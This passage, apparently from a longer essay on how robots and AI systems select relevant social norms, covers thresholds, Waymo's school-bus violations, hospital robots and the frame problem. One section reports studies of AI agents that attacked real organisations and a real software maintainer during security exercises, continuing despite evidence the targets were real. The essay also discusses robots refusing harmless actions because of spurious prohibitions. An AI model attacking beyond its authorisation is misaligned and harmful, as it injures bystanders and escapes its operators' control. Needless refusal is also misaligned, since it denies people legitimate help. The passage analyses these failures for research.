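The best threshold depends on how harmful a miss is relative to a spurious norm. If they are equally harmful, the high threshold is best, with 12 units of harm against 17 for the medium one and 47 for the low one. If a miss is five times as bad, the medium threshold is best, with 33 units against 52 for the high one and 51 for the low one. If a miss is 20 times as bad, the low threshold is best. The share of norms that the robot classifies correctly would be a poor guide, because a robot with an empty active set would be right about 180 of the 200 norms,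 or 90%, while one with the low threshold would be right about only 76.5%.

The measure d′, which showed how well people told local norms from nonlocal ones, is about 2.3 in every row of the table. So moving the threshold changes which mistakes the robot makes, but not how well its scores separate applicable norms from the rest. Better cues would improve the separation, and so would checking each norm's conditions after retrieving it. If such a check removed 80% of the spurious norms and never rejected an applicable one, the low-threshold robot would have one miss and about nine spurious norms, fewer of each than at the medium threshold.

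A lower threshold for serious norms, such as the washroom ban, also helps, but no threshold lets the robot retrieve a norm it never stored.

Spurious prohibitions are easy to underrate because they make a robot look careful, but a robot with 46 norms too many will keep declining to do harmless things. Tests of planners offer hints of this. When GPT-5.5 rejected leaving the room while a man changed his clothes, it may have activated a norm against leaving someone it was helping, but it may also have failed to see that the man was undressing, or missed the norm of giving him privacy. A yes-or-no answer doesn't show which of these happened. In *NormAct*, the planners that apparently gave up asking for directions had applied the norm against interrupting too broadly, though it did apply to people who were talking.

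### Driverless cars and school buses

The best-documented cases come from American roads, where drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or has extended its stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo's driverless taxis repeatedly drove past such buses. An onlooker would probably have guessed that the cars didn't know the rule or hadn't noticed the bus.

In *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), filed with the US road safety regulator NHTSA, Waymo reports that its cars had already stopped or were stopping for school buses. But the software is also designed to keep the cars out of the way of priority vehicles, which include school buses. While a car was waiting, the software sometimes classified it as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and the car drove on to clear the way.

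The bus had activated two norms, one to stop for it and one to keep out of its way. Only the first applied, but the second took precedence, even though it was spurious because a bus loading children doesn't need the road cleared. Waymo traced the behaviour to a software release of 20 August 2025 that changed how the cars predict what other road users are about to do. The rule about priority vehicles was older and had not caused this behaviour before. In effect, the release made that norm easier to activate, much as a lower threshold would have.

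The timing supports this explanation. Waymo deployed the release widely in mid-September, and the first known case followed on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then carried on. Waymo connected 12 traffic citations with the fault, all between 25 September and 14 November, and finished updating its 3,067 cars on 17 November. The update fixed the conflict between the two norms by giving staying put for a school bus priority over getting out of the way. Waymo mentions other improvements around school buses but does not say whether the cars still wrongly conclude that they are blocking one. If they do, the spurious norm to get out of the way still becomes active, but the norm to stay put now overrides it.

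A later incident had a different cause. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report from the agency that investigates transport accidents, describes how an empty Waymo car was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus in Austin, Texas, on the morning of 12 January 2026. The car then sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The bus's lights were flashing and its stop arms were out, but the assistant replied "No", and the car drove past.

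The car very likely knew the norm about school buses, because otherwise it would have had no reason to ask about their signals. The norm was not activated because a person gave the car false information. This is a missed activation under the definition, but better retrieval would not have prevented it, since the car handled the answer correctly. The case also shows a limit of the advice that an unsure robot should ask, because that advice depends on the answer being right.

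Five passenger vehicles also made the mistake of passing the same bus, four of them before the Waymo car did. A robot that learned norms by watching that stretch of road would have concluded that hardly anybody stops for school buses.

Waymo cars continued to pass school buses illegally after the software update. Talk 1370's *NTSB investigating another event involving Waymo vehicle illegally passing Austin school bus* reports one case on 25 March 2026. In November the regulator opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo cars to find out whether the remedy was adequate. According to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026), most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished the repair, and the regulator has yet to determine their causes. St-Pierre (2026), in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, reports that schools recorded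 19 violations in Austin and six in Atlanta. Waymo says it has received no school bus citation since March, but this doesn't show that the violations have stopped, because the car that passed a bus on 22 September 2025 didn't receive a citation either.

An activation error could explain some of these later incidents, but so could false answers from remote assistants or failures to detect the signals. To identify the cause of each incident, investigators would need to know whether the norm of stopping was active, whether the car's software again classified it as being in the way, and what any assistant had told it.

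The evidence is even weaker for a collision in January 2026, when a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica. The child reported minor injuries. Santa Monica Daily Press' *Federal safety board releases preliminary findings in Waymo student collision* says the regulator is examining whether the car was cautious enough for a place so close to a school. The car may have lacked a norm of extra caution near schools, but the collision alone is weak evidence of that, because a child can step out too late for even a careful driver to stop.

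### Hospital robots

Sometimes a robot does the same thing in two places and breaks a norm in only one of them. Mutlu and Forlizzi observed this in 2008 with an autonomous delivery robot in a hospital. Staff on the medical units resisted the robot. They had little tolerance for interruptions, and it often got stuck in traffic and clutter. Staff on the units for new mothers made it part of their routine. In *A robot as a co-worker?*, a summary of the study, Boinot explains that critical situations were rarer there, workers had less need to multitask, and someone was always on hand to load the linen.

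In this case, a robot that simply delivers on a programmed route is better described as lacking the medical unit's norm against interrupting than as failing to retrieve it. Only the second would be a missed activation, since it assumes the robot already had the norm. The repair is to give the robot norms for each unit before working on how it selects them.

The staff may also have objected to more than the robot's bad manners. Those on the medical units thought its burdens outweighed its benefits, and they would still have had to load a politer robot. The study is good evidence that the same behaviour can suit one ward and not another, but it provides little evidence about norm selection because the wards differed in workload and floor space as well as norms.

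The same doubt applies to the Moxi robots that MultiCare, a health system in Tacoma, Washington, introduced in 2023 to carry supplies and samples. MultiCare had suspended the programme by 2025. In *14 Robots Were Supposed to Help Nurses. The Experiment Failed*, nurses say the robots were annoying and got in the way, while administrators say they made no financial sense. A robot that got in a nurse's way may have missed the norm of letting staff pass, but a 300-pound robot in a narrow corridor could also have detected the nurse, planned to move aside and had no room to do so.

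### Software agents that treated real systems as a simulation

Mistakes about context need not involve a physical place. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) examines four cases in which AI agents broke into real organisations' systems during security exercises. Their instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the real internet. Anthropic first explained the incidents roughly as context errors, in which the agents kept applying the norms of an exercise outside it. It later withdrew that explanation because the agents had had plenty of evidence that the systems were real, and it concluded that they had tended to interpret this evidence in whatever way let them continue. Claude Mythos 5, the model in the most serious case, changed its behaviour little when the evidence was made clearer,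 until the evidence was unambiguous. Claude Opus 4.7 knew that its target was a real company but assumed that the exercise included it. It attacked much less often when the researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, so a mistaken context probably did explain part of its behaviour.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, replayed a similar incident from tests at the UK AI Security Institute, in which the same model had targeted a volunteer software maintainer. They restarted the agent from a summary of its earlier work and added up to 16 remarks indicating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Even with all 16, the agent attacked in every run. But when the researchers questioned it from the same starting point, it usually said that an attack would harm a real person. This is strong evidence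 that the agent's behaviour was not due only to misunderstanding the context, since correcting that misunderstanding should have stopped the attacks.

It does not rule out a missed activation. Depending on the model, between 43% and 89% of the runs that went ahead with the attack contained no explicit reasoning about real-world harm, as one would expect if the norm against harming strangers became active only when somebody asked about it. In the remaining runs the model considered the harm and went ahead anyway, so the norm was either outweighed by the task or dismissed because of a bad argument that the target was not real. When Järviniemi and colleagues added an explicit instruction not to attack, the agent obeyed in 22 of 25 runs. As with the police tape, this result is consistent with the norm having been either inactive or too weak to outweigh the task. The replays were themselves simulations,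 and a model that suspected this may have behaved differently than it would have on the real internet.

### How people judge a robot that breaks a norm

People distinguish between a robot that can't do something and one that does wrong. According to *Moral-Trust Violation vs Performance-Trust Violation by a Robot* (2021), earlier work by Clark found that people lose more trust in an automated system when it breaches integrity than when it lacks competence. *Trust regulation in Social Robotics* (2023) reports results consistent with this from a small experiment with a humanoid robot about 32 centimetres tall, which a human operator controlled throughout. People's moral trust in the robot dropped significantly after it violated their trust, while their trust in its performance did not change significantly. However, technical problems forced the researchers to exclude ten of the 24 participants,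 so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate drop in trust in the robot's performance. Overall trust rose again after the robot tried to restore it.

Failing to retrieve a norm is closer to incompetence, while overriding one is closer to a lack of integrity. People usually see only that the norm was broken, so which fault they suspect depends a good deal on how the robot explains itself. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes an experiment by Bai and Chen in which a robot that was helping people navigate gave different reasons for a failure. Blaming outside circumstances restored the most trust, and admitting to a lack of integrity restored the least. This gives manufacturers an awkward incentive, because "Someone told me that the bus's signals were off" will be better received than "I thought I was in the way", whichever is true.

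The timing of the explanation also matters. The same paper reports a simulated emergency in which fewer people followed a robot out of a building if it had tried to repair their trust after its mistake rather than during it. A robot that knowingly breaks a norm can explain at once, much as the surgeon who answers a phone in the library can mouth "emergency" to the other readers. A robot that has missed a norm can't, because it doesn't know there is anything to explain until somebody objects.

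Explanations seem to lose their effect when repeated. *Rethinking Trust Repair in Human-Robot Interaction* (2023) reports experiments with apologies, denials, explanations and promises. After three violations, none of the four had fully restored people's view of the robot's ability or integrity, and in one study the repairs made a significant difference to trust only after the second violation. When robots apologised, denied the fault or made a promise, people also judged human-like robots to have less integrity than machine-like ones.

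Activation errors tend to repeat. A robot that mistakes a hospital ward for a waiting room and wakes the patients today will probably do the same tomorrow, even if it apologises each time. People who stop trusting it on that ward are therefore judging it correctly, and a more persuasive apology would only keep them relying on a robot that still makes the mistake.

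## The frame problem: deciding which norms are relevant without checking them all

A robot usually can't tell when it has missed a relevant norm, because the norms it has selected don't show which ones are missing. To be sure it had missed none, it would have to check every norm it knows, which selection is supposed to avoid. Philosophers call this difficulty the frame problem, a name they took from a narrower problem in logic.

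### What an action leaves unchanged

In 1969 the computer scientists John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes were trying to make programs reason about actions in formal logic. In one of their examples, a person looks up a number in a phone book and dials it. They could not prove that the call would go through until they added a statement that someone who has a telephone still has it after looking up a number. Logicians call such statements frame axioms. A program with 100 actions and 1,000 properties to track would need almost 100,000 of them, nearly all stating the obvious.

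The remedy is to assume that an action changes nothing unless there is evidence that it does. Classical logic cannot express this default, because adding a premise to a classical argument never removes a conclusion, whereas a default must give way to exceptions. Researchers therefore developed non-monotonic logics, in which new information can cancel an earlier conclusion. This took them well into the 1990s, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Frame Problem* now describes the narrow problem as more or less solved. The event calculus uses the same default in its rule that a norm stays in force until an event terminates it.

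The philosopher Jerry Fodor objected that the default depends on the assumption that most actions leave most things unchanged. This usually holds in a library, where pushing a trolley across the reading room changes hardly any of the norms that apply. A fire alarm changes nearly all of them at once, but a builder can handle that by listing the alarm's effects, so this exception is not the main difficulty for norms.

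### Finding what matters

In *Cognitive Wheels*, Dennett (1984) used the name for a much wider problem and introduced it with three imaginary robots. Each has to rescue its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The first, R1, pulls out the wagon holding its battery. It knows that the bomb is also on the wagon, but doesn't realise that the bomb will come along. The designers make the next robot, R1D1, deduce the consequences of its plans. The bomb goes off while it is working through irrelevant ones, such as whether pulling the wagon will change the colour of the walls. The last robot, R2D1, sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant ones, and the bomb goes off while it is still listing the ones to ignore.

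A library robot built like R2D1 would let the phone ring while it worked out that the norms for tipping, jogging paths and police tape were irrelevant to the call. Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". Wheeler's *Cognition in Context* (2008) describes it as the difficulty of explaining, without appealing to magic, how a system can be sensitive to what is relevant in its context.

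In *Reaction to Dennett's 1982 Cognitive Wheels* (1985), McCarthy proposed keeping the name "frame problem" for the narrow problem, which he thought essentially solved, and finding another name for the rest. Sperber and Wilson (1996), in *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory*, call Fodor's version the "loosest and grandest" of the reinterpretations, and Chow (2013) counts six versions in all. For norm selection, only the wide problem of finding what is relevant without examining everything is still open.

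Better knowledge would not solve the frame problem. Dennett imagines that R1D1 knows the exact probability of every effect of its actions, including a 99.7% chance that the bomb stays on the wagon when the wagon moves. The robot still has to find that fact among all the others before time runs out. In the same way, a robot could have a perfectly accurate uncertainty interval for each of ten thousand norms and still fail to retrieve the one it needs. McCarthy adds that stored knowledge is useless without a mechanism that uses it.

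### The argument applied to norms

Applied to norms, the problem takes the form of an argument with four premises:

1. Almost any fact can make some norm relevant.
2. A robot cannot check every norm against every fact in the time it has.
3. A robot can safely skip a norm only if it knows that the norm is irrelevant.
4. To know that a norm is irrelevant, the robot has to check it.

If all four premises are true, the robot can neither check all its norms nor safely skip any. Yet people choose their norms quickly and fairly well, so either at least one premise is false or the way people choose is not completely safe.

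The claim that almost any fact can matter comes from Fodor, who thought that nobody can limit in advance what might bear on a belief or a plan. The time of day seems irrelevant to most of what a library robot does, but it matters in Britain at eleven o'clock on the morning of 11 November, when people fall silent for two minutes. A dog under a table is irrelevant to a robot with a trolley unless it is a working guide dog, which people should not distract.

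The claim that checking is infeasible usually rests on a count of possible situations. Twenty features, each either present or absent, give 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, situations. Each further feature doubles the number, so 30 features give more than a billion. A builder who tested one situation per second would need about 12 days for 20 features and about 34 years for 30.

These figures rule out building a table with one entry per situation or testing a robot in every situation, but a robot is only ever in one situation at a time. With ten thousand norms of three conditions each, it has 30,000 conditions to check, which a computer can do in a moment if it already has the facts. But if one condition in twenty requires a one-second look around the room, the robot will spend 1,500 seconds, or 25 minutes, gathering facts. When planning, the robot also has to check the situations that its own actions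 would bring about. Even ten possible actions at each of six steps make a million plans, and this is where Malle and colleagues feared a computational explosion.

### Limiting the facts that can matter

A builder can limit how many facts matter to a robot by choosing where it works. Malle and colleagues suggest this for nursing homes and cafeterias. A robot that clears cafeteria tables might need 40 norms and a dozen facts. It could check all 480 combinations of norm and fact before each movement, so the frame problem would hardly arise. According to Dennett, an early robot called Shakey could likewise consider every frame axiom because its surroundings were so bare.

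The builder of such a robot has already decided what is relevant, and the robot relies on that decision. Dennett makes this point about scripts, which he describes as attempts to solve in advance the frame problems an agent is likely to meet. He adds that such systems typically cannot recover gracefully when events depart from the script. McCarthy's note describes a related fault that AI researchers call brittleness. A program that has drawn only true conclusions can start drawing false ones when someone gives it more true facts, because its designers debugged it for the facts it had.

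Suppose a customer faints at a table in the cafeteria. If "a person is unconscious" is not among the dozen facts, the robot will take the plate away and move on. A robot with a restricted domain therefore still has to recognize when it is no longer in the situation its builder planned for. That is much easier than telling apart every kind of place, and restricting the domain may well be a reasonable choice for a robot that staff can switch off. It does not help with a household robot, whose owners will expect it to cope with whatever happens in a home.

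### Checking more, faster

Shanahan and Baars (2005), in *Applying global workspace theory to the frame problem*, dispute the premise that checking is infeasible. They answer Fodor's claim that the whole of what a person believes is far too large to search by arguing that the amount of computation depends entirely on how one searches. A program can find any item in a well-organised tree of a billion in about 30 steps, and search engines take a fraction of a second to find every page that mentions two given words.

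The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy accepts this but argues that it leaves the main question unanswered. A search engine can quickly find whatever mentions both bananas and mandolins, but it does not explain how anyone would work out that those were the things to search for. This objection has less force for norms than for beliefs in general, because a library robot could look up everything it sees, and 40 objects would need only 40 searches. The objection still applies when the deciding fact is one the robot would have to infer or find out, such as today's date or whether the visitor at the desk has just been bereaved.

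Shanahan and Baars rely on parallel competition more than on fast searching. They adopt Baars's global workspace theory, which holds that the brain contains many specialist processes working at the same time. Each process evaluates how relevant its own information is, and the workspace broadcasts the winner's information to all the others. When someone sees an elephant in an inkblot, the blot has activated a process that constantly monitors for elephant shapes, so the person doesn't have to check faces, butterflies and other candidates one by one.

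In a robot of this kind, each norm could have its own small process that detects when the norm's conditions are met. The process for the quiet norm would respond to shelves and readers, and the process for the guide dog norm would respond to a harness. Because no norm would be skipped, the robot would never have to prove that skipping one was safe. Shanahan and Baars cite encouraging figures from models of reasoning by analogy, which also requires finding a useful item in a large memory. In one model, called MAC/FAC, a separate matcher compares each stored case with the present one. With enough parallel hardware, comparing a million cases takes no longer than comparing ten.

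They did not apply the theory to norms, and doing so would probably cause problems. The processes can run in parallel, but they share one camera and one pair of wheels. If 1,500 of them need a closer look at something, they have to take turns, and the robot needs some way to decide which looks are worth taking. Each process also judges its own relevance, so the process for quiet will respond to shelves in a bookshop as strongly as it does in a library unless someone has taught it the difference. The design still requires context recognition, but divides it among the processes. The broadcast helps, since a process that recognises a children's party can share that result with all the others, but then the robot's choice of norms again depends on one process identifying the party correctly.

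### Skipping norms on a bet

A robot could also skip a norm when it reasonably expects the norm to be irrelevant, even if it doesn't know this for certain. Sperber and Wilson ask how the mind's expectations of relevance can be better than arbitrary when it cannot know beforehand what will turn out to be relevant. They concede that their theory does not solve the frame problem as Fodor defines it, but think the theory helps with the concerns behind it.

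Spreading activation is a way of forming such expectations. A robot that uses it never checks norms that have no link to a present cue, though some of them may be relevant. Programs that track a changing world take a similar risk by using what the AI researcher Drew McDermott called the "sleeping dog" strategy. For example, a robot that takes a teacup from a cupboard updates the cup's recorded location and leaves its other records alone. If there was a spoon in the cup, the spoon's recorded location will be wrong.

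Each norm a robot skips must be very unlikely to be needed, because the robot skips so many. Suppose it skips 9,950 of its ten thousand norms at every decision, and each skipped norm has a one in 100,000 chance of being needed. The robot will miss about one norm in every ten decisions. To reduce that to one in a thousand, the chance for each skipped norm would have to be about one in ten million. No builder could measure a rate that low for each norm, but a builder could practically count how many norms the robot misses per thousand decisions.

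Fodor objects that all such proposals take the hard part for granted. Everybody agrees that a mind with limited time must restrict which norms it considers, but he wants to know how it picks the right ones. A robot that uses association picks them from past experience, because a cue brings up the norms that mattered when the cue was present before. This works as long as the new situation resembles the old ones in the relevant ways, so the robot's choices are sound in an ordinary library and doubtful at a birthday party held in one. To know when to distrust its associations, the robot would have to recognise that the context was unusual.

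### Ruling out norms without checking them

The remaining replies concern the premise that a robot must check a norm to know that it is irrelevant. If norms are indexed by context, a robot can rule out thousands with a single judgement. Once it has identified its location as a library, for example, it can skip the norms for swimming pools without examining each one.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued that this leads to a regress. To recognise a context, an agent has to pick out the relevant features, but which features are relevant depends on a wider context. Shelves of books suggest a library in a public building, but in a furniture showroom the books are there to help sell the shelves. The robot must therefore know what kind of building it is in, and recognising that depends on a still wider context.

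In practice, builders stop the regress by fixing the features in advance. Jackson and colleagues' place-recognising robot had learned which parts of a laser scan to compare, so it never had to work out which were relevant. Dreyfus said that robots that respond directly to fixed features of their surroundings "finesse rather than solve the frame problem" because they cannot detect changes in what those features mean. His criticism seems to apply to a robot that would correctly identify the reading room but fail to detect the party in it.

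Malle and colleagues' listing task gives the best evidence that people tie norms to contexts. But they count the question of what a context is, and what makes two contexts the same or different, among "the thorniest problems in cognitive science", and they write that it is currently unknown how people keep track of so many contexts. So although indexing norms by context enormously reduces the checking a robot has to do, the robot must still work out which context it is in, which depends on what is going on as well as on the place.

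A robot can rule out irrelevant prohibitions without assessing its surroundings. People seem to look up a prohibition mostly when they consider the forbidden action. A robot that did the same could ignore a ban on lighting candles as long as it had no plan to light any, since the plan alone is enough to be certain that the ban is irrelevant to its next action. Of all the replies to the frame problem, this one comes closest to solving part of it instead of shifting it elsewhere.

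But side effects limit this method, as they did with the squeaking trolley. R1 considered that it would pull out the wagon, but not that the same movement would pull out the bomb. A movement can be described in any number of ways, and the robot has to find the description that the prohibition uses. The method also doesn't work for prescriptions, because planning to sit still on a bus will not lead a robot to look up the duty to offer its seat.

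### Learned relevance in large models

Large language models don't fit the argument well, because they have no list of norms to check or skip. Training adjusts billions of numbers in the model, and what the model learns about libraries is spread across them. When the model receives a description of a scene, its response time depends on its size and the length of the text, not on how many norms it has learned.

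The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the wide problem as one about the sentence-like representations of classical AI, though it adds that some philosophers think it also arises for neural networks. Fodor doubted that any known kind of computation could explain how people find what is relevant, and called this a mystery. Large models are computations, and they often raise the right consideration in situations nobody prepared them for, for example that a resident is about to wash with the guest towel. This makes Fodor's pessimism hard to maintain as a claim about what machines can do. He could still say that his doubts were about rules operating on sentences, and that nobody has shown such rules to be enough.

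Language models have done more to reduce the computation needed to find relevant norms than to identify those norms correctly. In *NormAct*, planners without a hint usually missed the norm, even though they had the time and much of the knowledge they needed. Newer models are probably better at this, but a language model still recognises the context and selects the norm in a single step that is hard to inspect.

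Even if a language model always found the relevant norm, it would still be unclear whether people select norms the same way. The model might be what Dennett calls a "cognitive wheel", a design that works well but is nothing like what happens in a living brain, just as wheels work well although no animal rolls along on them. That should concern psychologists who hope to learn from robots how people select norms, though it need not matter to robot builders.

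### Norms that no list of rules captures

If no one can say in advance which facts are relevant, perhaps no one can write the norms down completely either. Horgan and Timmons argue for a similar conclusion about morality in *What does the frame problem tell us about moral normativity?* (2009). They think that what the frame problem shows about human thinking supports the view that general principles without exceptions cannot fully capture morality, and that people can master it anyway.

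The claim about mastery seems better supported than the claim about what morality is like. People learn to behave well without being able to state exceptionless rules, and if the frame problem shows that they don't think by applying such rules, it explains how that is possible. But how people think is weaker evidence of what morality is like. Children learn to speak grammatically without knowing any grammar, and this doesn't show that their language has no rules. Horgan and Timmons say only that the lessons of the frame problem "bode well" for their conclusion.

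Their position is close to particularism, which the philosopher Jonathan Dancy has defended. Dancy argues that a consideration that favours an action in one case may be irrelevant in another, or even count against it. In one of his examples, someone borrows a book and then learns that the lender had stolen it from a library. Having borrowed a book is normally a reason to return it to the lender, but here it isn't. If reasons generally work this way, a robot with a finite list of norms will eventually meet a case in which one of its norms supports the wrong action.

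One reply is to repair the rule. Perhaps the reason was always to return borrowed things to whoever has a right to them, rather than to the lender. Particularists answer that the repaired rule will have exceptions too. In an early example from Plato's *Republic*, the rightful owner of a weapon has gone mad and asks for it back. This exchange can go on for a long time, much like a puzzle of McCarthy's, retold by Dennett, in which travellers have to cross a river in a small boat and a solver keeps proposing a bridge, a helicopter or a winged horse because nobody has excluded them.

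Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith have a more general objection. People learn which actions are right from a limited number of examples and then largely agree about new cases. They could hardly do this if right actions had no pattern in common. A particularist can accept that there is a pattern but deny that anyone could write it down as a principle. Trained networks make this answer more plausible, since they pick up many regularities that their builders cannot put into words.

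Brad Hooker worries that if people decided every case afresh, without principles, others would find it hard to predict what they would do, and so hard to trust them. This matters even more with robots. A hospital that lets a robot onto its wards wants to know beforehand that the robot will not film patients, and few hospitals would accept an assurance that it will judge each case on its merits.

The dispute is less stark for someone building a robot, because even Dancy allows that some considerations count in a certain direction by default, unless something in the situation interferes. Researchers developed non-monotonic logic to handle such rules. A robot can keep "be quiet in the library" as a default, drop it when someone is choking, and learn further exceptions later without rewriting the rule. It still has to detect that someone is choking, which the logic can't do. Many of the norms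 a robot needs are also simpler than moral ones. The rule that visitors show a card before borrowing a book exists because a library adopted it, and the library can write down most of what it means.

### How good is good enough

Nobody solves the frame problem perfectly. According to Malle and colleagues, people "usually (though certainly not always)" think of the right norms. Dennett suspects that people avoid disaster less by planning well than by checking their progress often and remembering stories about others' mistakes.

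Researchers disagree about whether this matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, McDermott sought to make the problem look less threatening by pointing out that people often fail to foresee consequences even when they have all the information to work them out. Shanahan and Baars, who otherwise oppose Fodor, side with him here and call human fallibility a "red herring", because people still succeed remarkably often and that success needs explaining. This seems right as an argument about the mind. But someone building a robot also needs to know whether its misses are rare and mild enough for people to live with, and human performance is a natural starting point for judging that.

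A robot that misses relevant norms no more often than people do can still be worse if its misses are more serious. Suppose a robot and a human hospital porter each miss one relevant norm in a hundred. If the porter's misses are all trivial and a tenth of the robot's involve patients' privacy, the hospital should not treat them as equals. Robots that share software can also repeat the same error, whereas a porter who forgets a norm does so alone. The fault that sent Waymo's cars past school buses, for example, was in software that some three thousand vehicles shared. A robot that will run in thousands of copies therefore needs a lower rate of serious misses than the people it works beside.

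People also correct their mistakes quickly. Someone who talks too loudly in a library notices the heads turning and stops. Dennett suggests that a robot making a snack should be "surprised" when the mayonnaise turns out to be concrete, because surprise shows that it had expected something else. A robot could likewise work with a small active set of norms most of the time and search its whole store only when people react in a way it did not expect. The 25-minute check, or as much of it as the robot had time for, would then be needed only occasionally.

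Waiting for a reaction such as a frown before searching for more norms only works when somebody notices the violation. If the robot passes a visitor's borrowing record on to an employer, the visitor may never find out, and so may never react. The robot needs to apply norms of this kind without waiting for a cue, for instance by checking every picture it takes and every fact about a person that it is about to repeat.
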